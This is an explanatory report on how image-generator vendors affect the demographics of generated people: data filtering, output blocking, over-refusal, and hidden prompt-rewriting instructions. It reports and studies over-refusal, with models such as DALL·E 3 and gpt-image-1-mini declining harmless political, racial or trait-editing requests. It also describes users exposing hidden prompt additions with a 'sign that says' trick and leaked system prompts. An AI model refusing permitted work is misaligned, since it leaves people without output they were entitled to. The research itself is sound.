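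A list of descents can easily count one group twice and leave others out, as the examples in OpenAI's old instruction did. It named six: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. A chat model that chose evenly among them would make a third of people white, because "Caucasian" and "White" are both on the list, and none East Asian or Indigenous. OpenAI offered these only as examples, but they were still an odd starting point for the model.

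A target based on skin tone does not solve this, because people of different races can have the same skin tone. A system could match Firefly's target exactly and still leave out an ethnic group. Engelmann and Susser doubt that any list could solve the problem, because groups have no fixed boundaries and their members disagree about how to portray them. If a vendor averages those disagreements into one target, it favours some members' views over others'.

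Vendors also choose which attributes to balance. OpenAI's instruction covered descent and gender, and Firefly's method covered gender and skin tone. Neither included age, although generated people are rarely old. Using population share for age would not work for most occupations. About a fifth of Americans are under 18, so about 20 of every 100 generated doctors would be children. A vendor needs to base its age target on the profession, even if it uses population share for race.

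Conitzer and Leben ask whether targets should also cover disability and religion. Many disabilities do not show in a photograph, and religion usually shows only through clothing or symbols. A vendor would have to depict them with signs such as a wheelchair or a headscarf, which could create new stereotypes. Each added attribute also multiplies the number of combinations. Five races, two genders and three age bands make 30 combinations, and adding whether a person has a disability makes 60, so 100 pictures of doctors, split evenly, would include fewer than two of each.

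## Filtering training data and blocking outputs

A vendor that tries to keep sexual and violent material out of its pictures can also change who appears in them, even if it has set no demographic target. It can remove the material from the training data, or block individual requests and pictures once people are using the product.

### How DALL·E 2's filter removed women

In 2022 OpenAI described how it filtered the training data for DALL·E 2. The company wanted to remove images of graphic violence and sex from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures collected from the internet. It trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each category, had people label the difficult cases, and then ran the classifiers over the whole collection. It set them to catch nearly everything objectionable, even if they also caught many harmless pictures, because it is easier to train a model on more data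 later than to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI gave no counts, but the models differed only in whether their training data was filtered, so the comparison is much better evidence that filtering caused the change than an audit of a finished product would be.

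OpenAI suggested two explanations for why the filter removed more pictures of women. Pictures on the internet may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have wrongly flagged pictures of women more often. OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering, and found that "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. This confirms that the filter affected women more, but it doesn't show how many of the removed pictures were really sexual or violent.

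### Reweighting what was left

OpenAI did not put the pictures back. Instead, it gave each remaining picture a weight that determined how much it counted in training. A weight of 2 has about the same effect as including the picture twice. To set the weights, OpenAI trained another classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered collections, and had it estimate which collection a picture came from. The weight was:

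w(image) = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so a picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter removes 14% of the pictures of women and 6% of those of men. That leaves 860 of women and 940 of men, so the share of women falls from 50% to 47.8%. A classifier that used only gender would give a picture of a woman a 51.1% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, which is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.478). Dividing that by the 48.9% chance that it came from the filtered collection gives the picture a weight of about 1.05. A picture of a man would get a weight of about 0.96. With these weights, the 860 pictures of women would count as about 900, as would the 940 of men, making the split even again.

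The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving picture the same weight, so the mix would not change. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP, a model that measures how well a text and a picture match. This classifier could detect broad categories that the filter had made rarer, but could not learn exactly which pictures the filter would remove.

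OpenAI reported that reweighting changed the reductions for "man" and "woman" from 14% and 6% to 1% and −1%, the last being a slight rise. Elsewhere on the same page, OpenAI gives the earlier reductions as 6% for "man" and 14% for "woman", so it is unclear which word ended up at which figure. Either way, the gap between them shrank from eight points to two.

OpenAI also trained the filtered model further with the new weights, and the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had checked. But the unfiltered model already drew mostly male CEOs, and OpenAI was not trying to correct that. Reweighting also cannot restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely.

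A shift of about two points in the overall share of women seems too small to explain why almost all the CEOs in the images became male. The filter may have removed far more women from business pictures than from others, or the model may have amplified a small change in its data, but OpenAI did not establish which.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

In 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3, which gave the model more training pictures, and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI published no figures on how much the change reduced the bias against generating women. The early version of DALL·E 3 drew mostly women, but OpenAI says DALL·E 2 had similar tendencies, so the looser filters are not an obvious explanation.

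Filters with other purposes can also remove some groups more than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a filter that uses CLIP to select training pictures from CommonPool, a large public collection of pictures and captions. The filter disproportionately removed data associated with women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions. It often removed a larger share of the data on groups that were already rare than on common ones, which made the imbalance worse. Even when combined with a filter for sexual content, it let some explicit pictures through.

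Loosening a training filter can lead a model to produce more sexual pictures, because it learns from more of them. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, such as one about a person having a picnic, and the problem was most noticeable with women. OpenAI dealt with this partly by checking the finished pictures.

### Checks on requests and pictures

When someone used DALL·E 3, ChatGPT could refuse the request, classifiers and blocklists screened the text, and an output classifier checked the picture for sexual content. If the output classifier flagged a picture, the system could redraw it, using the same classifier to steer the image away from such content. On prompts chosen to provoke suggestive pictures, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7%. Redrawing probably skews who appears in the pictures less than blocking does, because the user may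 still get a picture of a woman.

Hao, Kumar and colleagues at Google measured the effect of blocking alone in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023). They generated 40,904 pictures with a diffusion model and simulated a filter that blocked the 5% with the highest scores for sexual content. For prompts that did not mention gender, such as "a doctor sits in an office", the filter would have blocked 4.8% of the pictures showing only feminine-looking people and 3.1% of those showing only masculine-looking people.

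A picture of a woman was therefore about one and a half times as likely to be blocked, but this would only shift an even split to 49.6% women. When the prompt stated a gender, the filter blocked nearly equal shares of feminine-looking (3.6%) and masculine-looking (3.7%) pictures. In a smaller set of matched prompts, such as "a female doctor" and "a male doctor", it blocked more men (2.4%) than women (1.2%). These results come from one model whose training data excluded most explicit pictures. A stricter filter, or a model trained on less filtered data, could produce different results.

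Hao and colleagues also suggested using output checks to steer the mix deliberately. If eight pictures in a batch of ten show men, the system could discard three of those and generate replacements until the batch is even. The system has to check the whole batch, and it can take many extra pictures to balance it. If the model draws a woman only 20% of the time, producing the three extra women takes about 15 attempts on average.

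OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) describes the newer checks in more detail. A language model first compares the request with the company's policies and can refuse it. A safety reasoning model then monitors the inputs and the finished picture, and can block at either stage. OpenAI trained this model to consider the user's intent as well as the content policies.

OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The main version, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, produced an acceptable picture for 77.0% of them. The checks blocked another 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. For sexual content, the checks blocked 89.1%. Because the test included no harmless requests, it can't measure how often the system blocks them. OpenAI reports the results by policy area, not by the gender or race of the people depicted,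 so they don't show whether the reasoning model treats groups more evenly than older classifiers did.

### Whose pictures go missing

Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and researchers have begun to test for it. *OVERT* (2025) is a benchmark with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories that image models might mistake for harmful ones. Over-refusal affects who appears in images if a system refuses harmless requests to depict some people more often than others.

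While collecting revised prompts, Urman and colleagues asked for everyday scenes in 31 combinations of language and place, and retried each request that a system refused. In January 2025, almost all of DALL·E 3's refusals were for political prompts, such as "an opposition politician", and its refusal rate varied greatly by place.

| Political prompts about | Language | Refusal rate for DALL·E 3 |
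|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Simplified Chinese | 72% |
| Taiwan | Traditional Chinese | 66% |
| Ukraine | Ukrainian | 52% |
| Russia | Russian | 50% |
| US, UK, India and Australia | English | Under 17% |

Each prompt was in a language of the place it described, so the language as well as the country may have triggered the refusals. In the spring of 2026, GPT-Image-1.5 refused no more than 20% of the prompts in any category and showed no major skew, and Imagen 4 refused none. Even DALL·E 3 eventually produced a picture for 98% of the prompts. The gap was therefore confined to one subject, but anyone trying to illustrate an article about Chinese or Ukrainian politics would have noticed it.

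More recently, Dai and colleagues found that Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 44.0% of their prompts about race, 29.9% of those about religion and 19.0% of those about professions. GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture for only 0.3% of all requests. Dai and colleagues think the refusals were triggered by combining a word for a group of people with a request to describe them. One prompt that failed on all three attempts was "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook". But another prompt that failed all three times, about a bartender who had just taken an order, named no ethnic or religious group.

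Some of these prompts are also odd requests for an image generator, and in Google's chat interface the model answered similar ones with text. It may sometimes have misinterpreted the prompt rather than classified it as unsafe. Users had already complained in 2024 that Gemini refused some requests for people of a stated race.

The clearest evidence that moderation differs by gender comes from requests for text, not images. In *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o*, Balestri (2024) asked the model for written instructions about sexual or violent acts. It complied with 56% of the requests that specified a man and 7% of those that specified a woman. Balestri (2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.0 in *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, and the rates were 68% for men and 33% for women. Each figure rests on only four requests, repeated 30 times, so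 the size of the gaps depends heavily on which acts Balestri chose.

Gemini's smaller gap in refusal rates isn't necessarily an improvement, because a vendor can equalise the rates by allowing more harmful content. Gemini complied with a request about killing a woman 47% of the time, whereas ChatGPT-4o never did. Balestri questions whether equalising rates this way counts as progress.

The 2024 study also included a small image test, in which every request for nudity failed, whether for a man or a woman. It therefore found no gender gap in images, and the text results do not establish that one exists.

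Refusal rates are also a poor measure of whether the rules are fair. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, argues that moderation in GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 enforces a conservative idea of safety by excluding sex, some bodies and radical politics. It points out that people have long used similar ideas of respectability to keep women, queer people and racial minorities out of public life. A rule against nudity can apply equally to everyone and still exclude more of the work these artists want to make.

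### Requests about physical traits

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real harm. Without clear guidelines, the model had previously refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". Jang wrote that these refusals unintentionally implied that the traits were offensive. OpenAI kept stricter rules for pictures of people under 18.

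Later tests suggest that OpenAI's models still refused many requests of this general kind. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) took 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked two models to make each one look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and also gay or straight. They ran the main test around the end of 2025. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused about 24% of the requests even after five attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused almost none. The OpenAI model refused more often when the request included "gay" than "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic than for Black or white. It also sometimes refused and sometimes accepted exactly the same request.

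The study doesn't directly test the policy Jang described. Every request combined a race with a sexual orientation, so the results don't show how often the model would have refused a change of race alone. The two kinds of request also raise different problems, because body weight is visible and sexual orientation isn't. A model that agrees to make someone "look gay" has to rely on a stereotype.

The pictures suggest that the models did this. Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones, and the classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jang's argument is convincing for weight and other visible features, but it gives much less reason to accept a request that can only be met with a stereotype.

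## Hidden instructions that rewrite the prompt

A vendor can change who appears in its pictures by changing the words the image model receives, without retraining the model or blocking anything. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 2 in 2022 and with DALL·E 3 in 2023. It told users little about the method either time, so much of what outsiders know comes from users' experiments and from copies of the instructions they posted online.

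### Extra words for DALL·E 2

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for making DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. It applied to prompts that described a person without stating race or gender, such as "firefighter". Two days later, when OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) repeated the description with "CEO" as the example. Neither announcement explained how the technique worked, beyond saying that OpenAI applied it "at the system level".

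The only result OpenAI gave was that, after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. If this refers to the share of users who said so, that share was at most about 8% before the change. It could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI did not publish the starting share, the prompts, the number of users or a count of who appeared in the pictures.

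Users soon found a way to see part of the technique. Offert and Phan recount that Andy Baio posted results the same day from giving DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "black", "Asian" and "Africa". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. When Zhang asked for "a person holding a sign that says", DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A request for pixel art of a person with such a sign produced a woman and the word "FEMALE", and a request for a stick figure produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE".

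The test works because an image model tends to draw whatever words follow "a sign that says". Zhang typed nothing after "says", so the word on the sign had to come from somewhere else. If the system adds "black" to the end of the prompt, the image model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and draws that word on the sign.

### What the signs prove

Together, the signs are strong evidence that the system was adding words for race and gender to the ends of some prompts. Several users got such words in their images just after OpenAI had announced a change concerning race and gender. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt does. A single sign would be weak evidence, because image models sometimes produce stray text.

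The posted pictures do not show how many prompts the system changed or how often it chose each word, because people post the pictures that reveal an added word and leave out the blank or garbled signs. A blank sign doesn't show that the system added nothing. If it had put the word earlier, as in "a Black person holding a sign that says", the sign would have had no word to display. And the test can't rule out that OpenAI had also changed the image model.

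It is also unclear which prompts triggered the change. Baio's request, as Offert and Phan quote it, did not mention a person. Either the trigger was broader than OpenAI had said, or Offert and Phan shortened the request.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person without a race or gender, the system added both, "with weights based on the world's population". No one could have worked out those weights from the signs, and New Scientist could not check them because OpenAI declined to give it access to test the system.

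Offert and Phan write that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". Adding words to a prompt does leave the image model's associations unchanged, and any prompt that fails to trigger the addition still produces the old default. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford made a similar criticism in New Scientist, calling the change "a sticking plaster". But someone who types "firefighter" sees the output of the whole system, and added words can change that output as surely as retraining can, provided the image model follows them.

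### Mixed results from outside tests

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi tested DALL·E 2 three months after the announcement. For *A Friendly Face* (2023), they generated 24 portraits of "a person" and 12 for each of 32 adjectives, such as "powerful" and "unfriendly", and did the same with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. All three systems tended to draw light-skinned people when the prompt gave no adjective. DALL·E 2 did so less than the other two, but it still drew mostly men and young people.

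The skin colours are consistent with the system adding words for race. The majority of men is harder to explain, because weights based on the world's population should make about half the people women. The added words did not cover age, so there was no reason for the young majority to change. Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary because the sample was small. They also had no matching pictures from before July, so the difference from the other two systems may have existed before then.

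For "a poor person", all three systems tended to draw darker-skinned men. Adding races and genders to prompts at random should have weakened that link in DALL·E 2. The system may not have changed these prompts, or the image model's own associations may have outweighed the added words, but 12 pictures are too few to tell.

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, found even less sign of the change in pictures they generated with DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's API. Of 50 portraits of a person, 70% showed men and at least 70% showed white people. None showed anyone East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern. East and Southeast Asians make up more than a quarter of the world's population. If the system had added a race to every prompt in proportion to that population, and the model had drawn it, the chance of seeing none of them in 50 pictures would be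 less than one in a million. OpenAI may not have applied the technique to the API, or the technique may have changed far fewer prompts than OpenAI's description suggests.

Naik and Nushi also added such words themselves, and the image model's pictures did not always match them. At least 9% of the pictures of "a black mail carrier" showed white people. Adding a word for one attribute could also change another. Pictures of "an announcer" showed mostly men, while pictures of "a female announcer" showed mostly East Asian women. Any system that steers by rewriting prompts depends on how the image model responds to the new words.

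### Why DALL·E 3 already had a rewriter

DALL·E 2 worked with short prompts, and OpenAI added words to them only to steer the images, but DALL·E 3 needed longer prompts. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, explains that 95% of the captions used to train it were long, detailed ones written by another model. Image models tend to do badly with prompts unlike their training captions, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand short requests into long descriptions. OpenAI could then steer how people were depicted by adding a few lines to GPT-4's instructions.

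Betker and colleagues published one set of instructions for this expansion. The instructions contain no rule about diversity. They call for a description of 15 to 80 words and include an example in which "a man holding a sword" becomes "a pale figure with long white hair". A rewriter can therefore determine what a person looks like even without instructions to consider race.

OpenAI added demographic instructions for the released product. The people in its trial pictures had been mostly white, young and female. OpenAI writes that it deliberately chose to show more diverse groups when a request did not specify their make-up, accepting that the result might not match the population of any particular culture. The launch announcement, *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, mentioned only steps "to improve demographic representation across generated images" and referred readers to the system card, which describes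 the method but does not print the instructions.

### The instructions of October 2023

In October 2023, users posted what appeared to be DALL-E 3's full system prompt. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed it and noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. There are good reasons to think it was genuine. The Decoder found that the text was the same for different accounts, and Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, reproduced it independently and knew of no documented case of a leaked system prompt turning out to be wrong.

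Under the instructions, ChatGPT had to turn each request into four captions, unless the user asked for another number, and make them as diverse as possible. Each caption went to DALL·E 3 as a separate prompt. For pictures with people, ChatGPT had to state "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person" in direct, minimal terms and describe people's physical form. It had to leave descriptions of non-human subjects unchanged.

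The demand for direct terms makes sense because an image model can draw "a Hispanic woman" but not one "diverse" person. The October text allowed "various" and "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, an experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5, prompt rewriters that described visible features often worked better than those that only added the keyword "diverse".

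The instructions also required ChatGPT's choices to be "grounded in reality", with the example that the people in an occupation should not all have the same gender or race. This example requires variety rather than accuracy. The instructions gave no proportions, so a set of ten doctors could include either one woman or nine.

Other lines barred ChatGPT from changing the number of people requested, altering memes or the origins of fictional characters, or departing from the intent of the request. ChatGPT had to judge for itself when diversity would conflict with that intent. It also had to keep demographic changes minimal while writing captions of more than three sentences that described every part of the picture. Captions that long can include many details the user did not request.

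### "EQUAL probability"

A later version told ChatGPT to choose among all possible descents with "EQUAL probability". Conitzer and Leben quote this rule from a copy that Leben obtained in December 2023, but it also appears in a copy from 27 November, which Kotrotsos (2023) posted in *Dalle System prompt 27-11*. Willison's copy from late October does not contain it, so if the October and November copies are accurate, OpenAI added the rule in the month between them.

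| Date of copy | Pictures per request | Instructions about people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Four by default | State descent and gender for each person, in a minimal way; vary occupations |
| 27 November 2023 | One | State descent and gender for each person; vary occupations; give every descent equal probability |
| Early 2024 | Not reported | Descent and gender rule gone |

Conitzer discovered that OpenAI had removed the whole rule on descent and gender by January 2024, so the equal-probability line lasted about three months at most. Conitzer and Leben say the removal had obvious effects on the pictures, but they show only two, one of scientists and one of basketball players, which is too few to establish a new default. They do not know why OpenAI dropped the rule. The instructions they quote from mid-February 2024 are mostly about artists' styles, real people and copyrighted characters.

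A vendor can change this kind of steering quickly. OpenAI only had to edit text to remove the rule, whereas changing the image model would have required further training. Results from a test of DALL·E 3 in one month may therefore not hold in the next. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 in 2025, for example, the rule had been gone from ChatGPT's instructions for more than a year.

Even a vendor that had settled on equal shares as its target would have had trouble with this wording. As described earlier, "Caucasian" and "White" were both among the six examples of descents, so an even draw would make a third of people white. In a group of four people, with a separate draw for each, the chance that nobody is white is:

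(2/3)⁴ = 16/81 ≈ 20%

Small changes to the list make a large difference:

| List of descents | White people | Groups of four with no white member |
|---|---|---|
| The six examples as written | 33% | 20% |
| "Caucasian" and "White" merged | 20% | 41% |
| Merged, with East Asian added | 17% | 48% |

OpenAI told ChatGPT to use "all possible" descents, so the model could add descents missing from the examples, such as East Asian. But the instructions didn't include a full list, so nobody could check whether ChatGPT was following the rule without first choosing one.

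The rule also doesn't specify the mix within a group. If ChatGPT gave four people four different labels from the original six, each person would still be equally likely to get any label. But only 1 group in 15, or about 7%, would have no white member, and 40% would have both a "White" and a "Caucasian" person.

### Why a language model may not draw evenly

These calculations assume that ChatGPT could choose a label at random with the stated odds. To choose evenly among six descents, a language model has to give each a probability of about one sixth when the system draws the label. The words "EQUAL probability" are only more text for the model to process, and do not run a program that picks among the six with equal odds.

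Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with GPT-4o, a later model than the one that first wrote prompts for DALL·E 3. In 200 separate calls, they asked it to choose a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, and it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. When they asked for A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it gave A every time.

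The draw was working properly, but the model had already put nearly all of the probability on one answer. In some tests, its first choice was more than a million times as likely as the next. Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, could not fix this. Jang and colleagues calculate that turning a gap of that size into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's API allows no more than 2.

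Training a model to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the version trained to follow instructions was further from the requested mix than the version without that training. The versions without it were not reliable either.

GPT-4o matched the requested mix much more closely when it wrote a whole list of examples in one response than when it wrote each example in a separate call. Across five tasks, the average distance from the requested mix was 0.03 for lists and 0.52 for separate calls, where 0 is a perfect match. A model that writes a list can take its earlier entries into account. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) cautions that, for this reason, a balanced list doesn't show that a model can make independent random choices.

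In October 2023, ChatGPT wrote four captions at once, so it could follow a woman with a man or a Black doctor with a South Asian one. By late November, it wrote one at a time and could not see those it had written for other users. OpenAI asked this later version for equal probability, even though it had few other depictions to balance against unless one picture included several people.

ChatGPT can obey the instruction to "state a descent and gender for each person" in every caption, and anyone who reads a caption can check whether it did. The instructions also required equal probability, which is a property of thousands of captions together, so no single caption can satisfy or break that rule. In one of the tests, GPT-4o likewise followed a rule about individual answers but not one about proportions. Jang and colleagues told it to give two answers half the time each and three others never,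 and it avoided the three but always gave the same one of the two.

These tests used numbers and letters, so they do not show how far ChatGPT's choices of descent were from one sixth each. Differences in how users word their requests can also change which answer the model favours. That produces some variety, but not in the proportions OpenAI specified. Not all models fail every test. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models chose heads and tails nearly equally often in one language but almost always gave the same answer in another. Most did well when choosing a four-digit PIN.

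A vendor can avoid the problem by using ordinary code to pick the label at random, then having the language model work that label into the description. The weights that OpenAI's spokesperson described for DALL·E 2 would suit this method, although OpenAI has not said how it applied them.

### OpenAI's tests of the rewriting

Before the launch of DALL·E 3, OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriting. It tried ChatGPT with and without instructions tuned for diversity, and either stopped there or sent the prompt to a second language model for another rewrite. The scores in OpenAI's system card show how well each version did on a set of tasks that represented the company's ideal behaviour:

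| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (released) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points, while adding a second rewrite raised it by 10 to 13. OpenAI released a version without the second rewrite, which scored 64.0, to keep the product fast and simple.

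OpenAI does not explain why the second model helped so much. One plausible reason is that it had only one task, whereas ChatGPT also had to hold a conversation and follow rules about artists, public figures and picture sizes. If so, adding more text to ChatGPT's instructions might not have worked as well.

As OpenAI points out, the scores are meaningful only within this comparison. A score of 64.0 does not mean that 64% of prompts or pictures were diverse. The tests measured the rewritten prompts, so they don't show whether the image model followed them.

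The experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 did examine the pictures, and it suggests that rewriting prompts can have a large effect. In pictures of people at work, the share of people of colour rose from 25.4% to around 55% with three of the four language models that rewrote the prompts. Those models had different instructions from ChatGPT's and wrote for a different image model, so the result doesn't show how much effect OpenAI's rewriting had.

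### Details nobody requested

OpenAI reports that early versions of DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting often specified too much about what should appear in the image, which it calls over-grounding. The rewriter sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to non-human things. In one example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and a young white woman with freckles to a description of a golden palace with tiny potato kings. The October instructions told ChatGPT to adjust only human descriptions, possibly in response to such mistakes. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the mistakes happened before or after launch.

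Even a correct addition can change more than the person it describes. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred background changed along with the man. In another test, the prompt described a man with a guitar next to a woman playing the violin, and didn't give the woman's race. Calling the man "Asian" made the woman look Asian too, but calling him "African" did not change her in the same way. Because a person left undescribed may take on the race of someone nearby, there is a practical reason to specify every person separately, as the October instructions required. But each added description also risks changing something the user wanted to keep.

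## What automatic rewriting adds to a prompt

Vendors' instructions account for only some of the words that a rewriter adds. A language model that expands "a lawyer in Finland" into a full description must also supply the lawyer's clothes, the street and the weather, which it draws from its own associations. Urman and colleagues audited the revised prompts to separate these additions from the image model's choices, then tested whether the added words change the pictures. They measured how rewriting differs between countries, not races or genders, but their study is still the most direct evidence that rewriting can cause a skew.

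### The benchmark

For the audit, Urman and colleagues started with 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas, including family, work, housing, politics and policing. They sent each prompt once without a country, as a baseline. They then added a country and translated the prompt into a language people use there, so the version for Italy was "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations. Some countries appear in several languages (Switzerland in German, French and Italian), which makes 31 pairings of language and place and a total of 8,960 prompts, including the baseline.

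The researchers sent all of these prompts to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. GPT-Image-1.5 lets developers choose which language model rewrites the prompts, and the researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. It returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in languages other than English, so the researchers translated those back into English before comparing them.

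### Distance from the version with no country

The first score, contextual markedness, measures how far a revised prompt moves when the request names a country. A program called a sentence encoder turns each revised prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For a prompt p and a context c, meaning a country and language:

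Markedness(p, c) = 1 − cos(e(p, no country), e(p, c))

Here e is the vector of the revised prompt, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per vector, but this example uses two. If the revised "a living room" has the vector (1, 0) and the revised Italian version has (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. Each context's score is the average over its prompts.

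The US scored lowest in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the UK at 0.24 to 0.35 and then Germany. Finland in Finnish scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, with Middle Eastern and North African contexts close behind. Any two systems ranked roughly four in five pairs of contexts in the same order.

A high score is not necessarily a fault, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Finland. A rewriter's wording is also partly random, so even two rewrites of the same prompt would score above zero in practice, and much of the US score may be ordinary variation. Language may also have lowered the American and British scores, because those prompts were in English, like the baseline. But it cannot explain the whole ranking, since Germany, with prompts in German, scored lower than Australia and India did with prompts in English.

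### Snow in Finland, pyramids in Egypt

The second score, cultural flattening, measures whether a rewriter keeps adding the same few words for a country, whatever the subject. Urman and colleagues collected the words in each revised prompt that were not in the original, leaving out place names. They rated each word by TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high when a word is common for one context and rare for the others. The score averages two shares:

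Prevalence = distinctive words added / all different words added

Spread = prompts with at least one of the ten most distinctive words / all prompts

Flattening = (Prevalence + Spread) / 2

When calculating prevalence, a word counts as distinctive if its rating is in the top quarter for that system. If a rewriter adds 1,000 different words for Finland and 200 are distinctive, prevalence is 0.2. If at least one of the top ten words, such as "snow" or "birch", appears in 224 of the 280 prompts, spread is 0.8 and the flattening score is 0.5.

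Among the most affected contexts, Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages, and Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5. Only 15% to 22% of the words added for Swiss and Nordic contexts were distinctive, but the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

Spread is the more useful half of the score. Prevalence goes up when a rewriter draws on many distinctive words for a country, even if it uses them only where they fit, as it tended to for China and Ukraine. That pattern is close to the opposite of a narrow stereotype. Urman and colleagues say they used the ordinary average to penalise an imbalance between the halves, but a geometric mean would do that better (it gives 0.4 in the example).

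The words themselves are easier to interpret. These are the three most distinctive for five contexts:

| Context | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, in Finnish | winter, snow, lake | nordic, snowy, winter | pine, nordic, snow |
| Egypt, in Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx | pyramid, palm, arab | pyramid, koshary, palm |
| Mexico, in Spanish | cactus, mariachi, sombrero | picado, papel, talavera | picado, papel, mariachi |
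| China, in Simplified Chinese | han, uighur, hui | neon, lion, skyscraper | dragon, skyscraper, noodle |
| US, in English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle | suburban, porch, autumn | cab, suburban, brownstone |

DALL·E 3's rewriter changed the prompt "a person doing sports in Egypt" to describe a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. It placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in a nearby eucalyptus.

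### Do the added words change the picture?

Urman and colleagues tested whether the stereotyped words in revised prompts change the pictures, or whether an image model would draw the same scene without them. They took the original prompts for the US, UK, Australia and India, along with versions revised by GPT-5.4 nano, and gave both to two open models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They kept the other settings the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of pictures had to come from the rewriting. A third model then described every picture in words so that the researchers could compare the descriptions.

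With Flux, the revised prompts moved the pictures in all four contexts further from the version with no country. The median distance rose from 0.588 to 0.698 for the UK and from 0.529 to 0.627 for the US. The increases were smaller with SDXL, and the increase for India, from 0.775 to 0.780, was not statistically significant.

These distances do not show on their own that the pictures became more stereotyped. The reference point was a picture from an unrevised prompt, so any embellishment would increase the distance, and "sunset" and "sunrise" were among the words that became more common in SDXL's pictures. The counts for particular words are stronger evidence:

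| Word in the picture's description | Context | Model | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "union" (as in Union Jack) | UK | Flux | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| "union" | UK | SDXL | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| "desert" | Australia | Flux | 0% | 14.3% |
| "desert" | Australia | SDXL | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| "suburban" | US | Flux | 1.8% | 12.9% |
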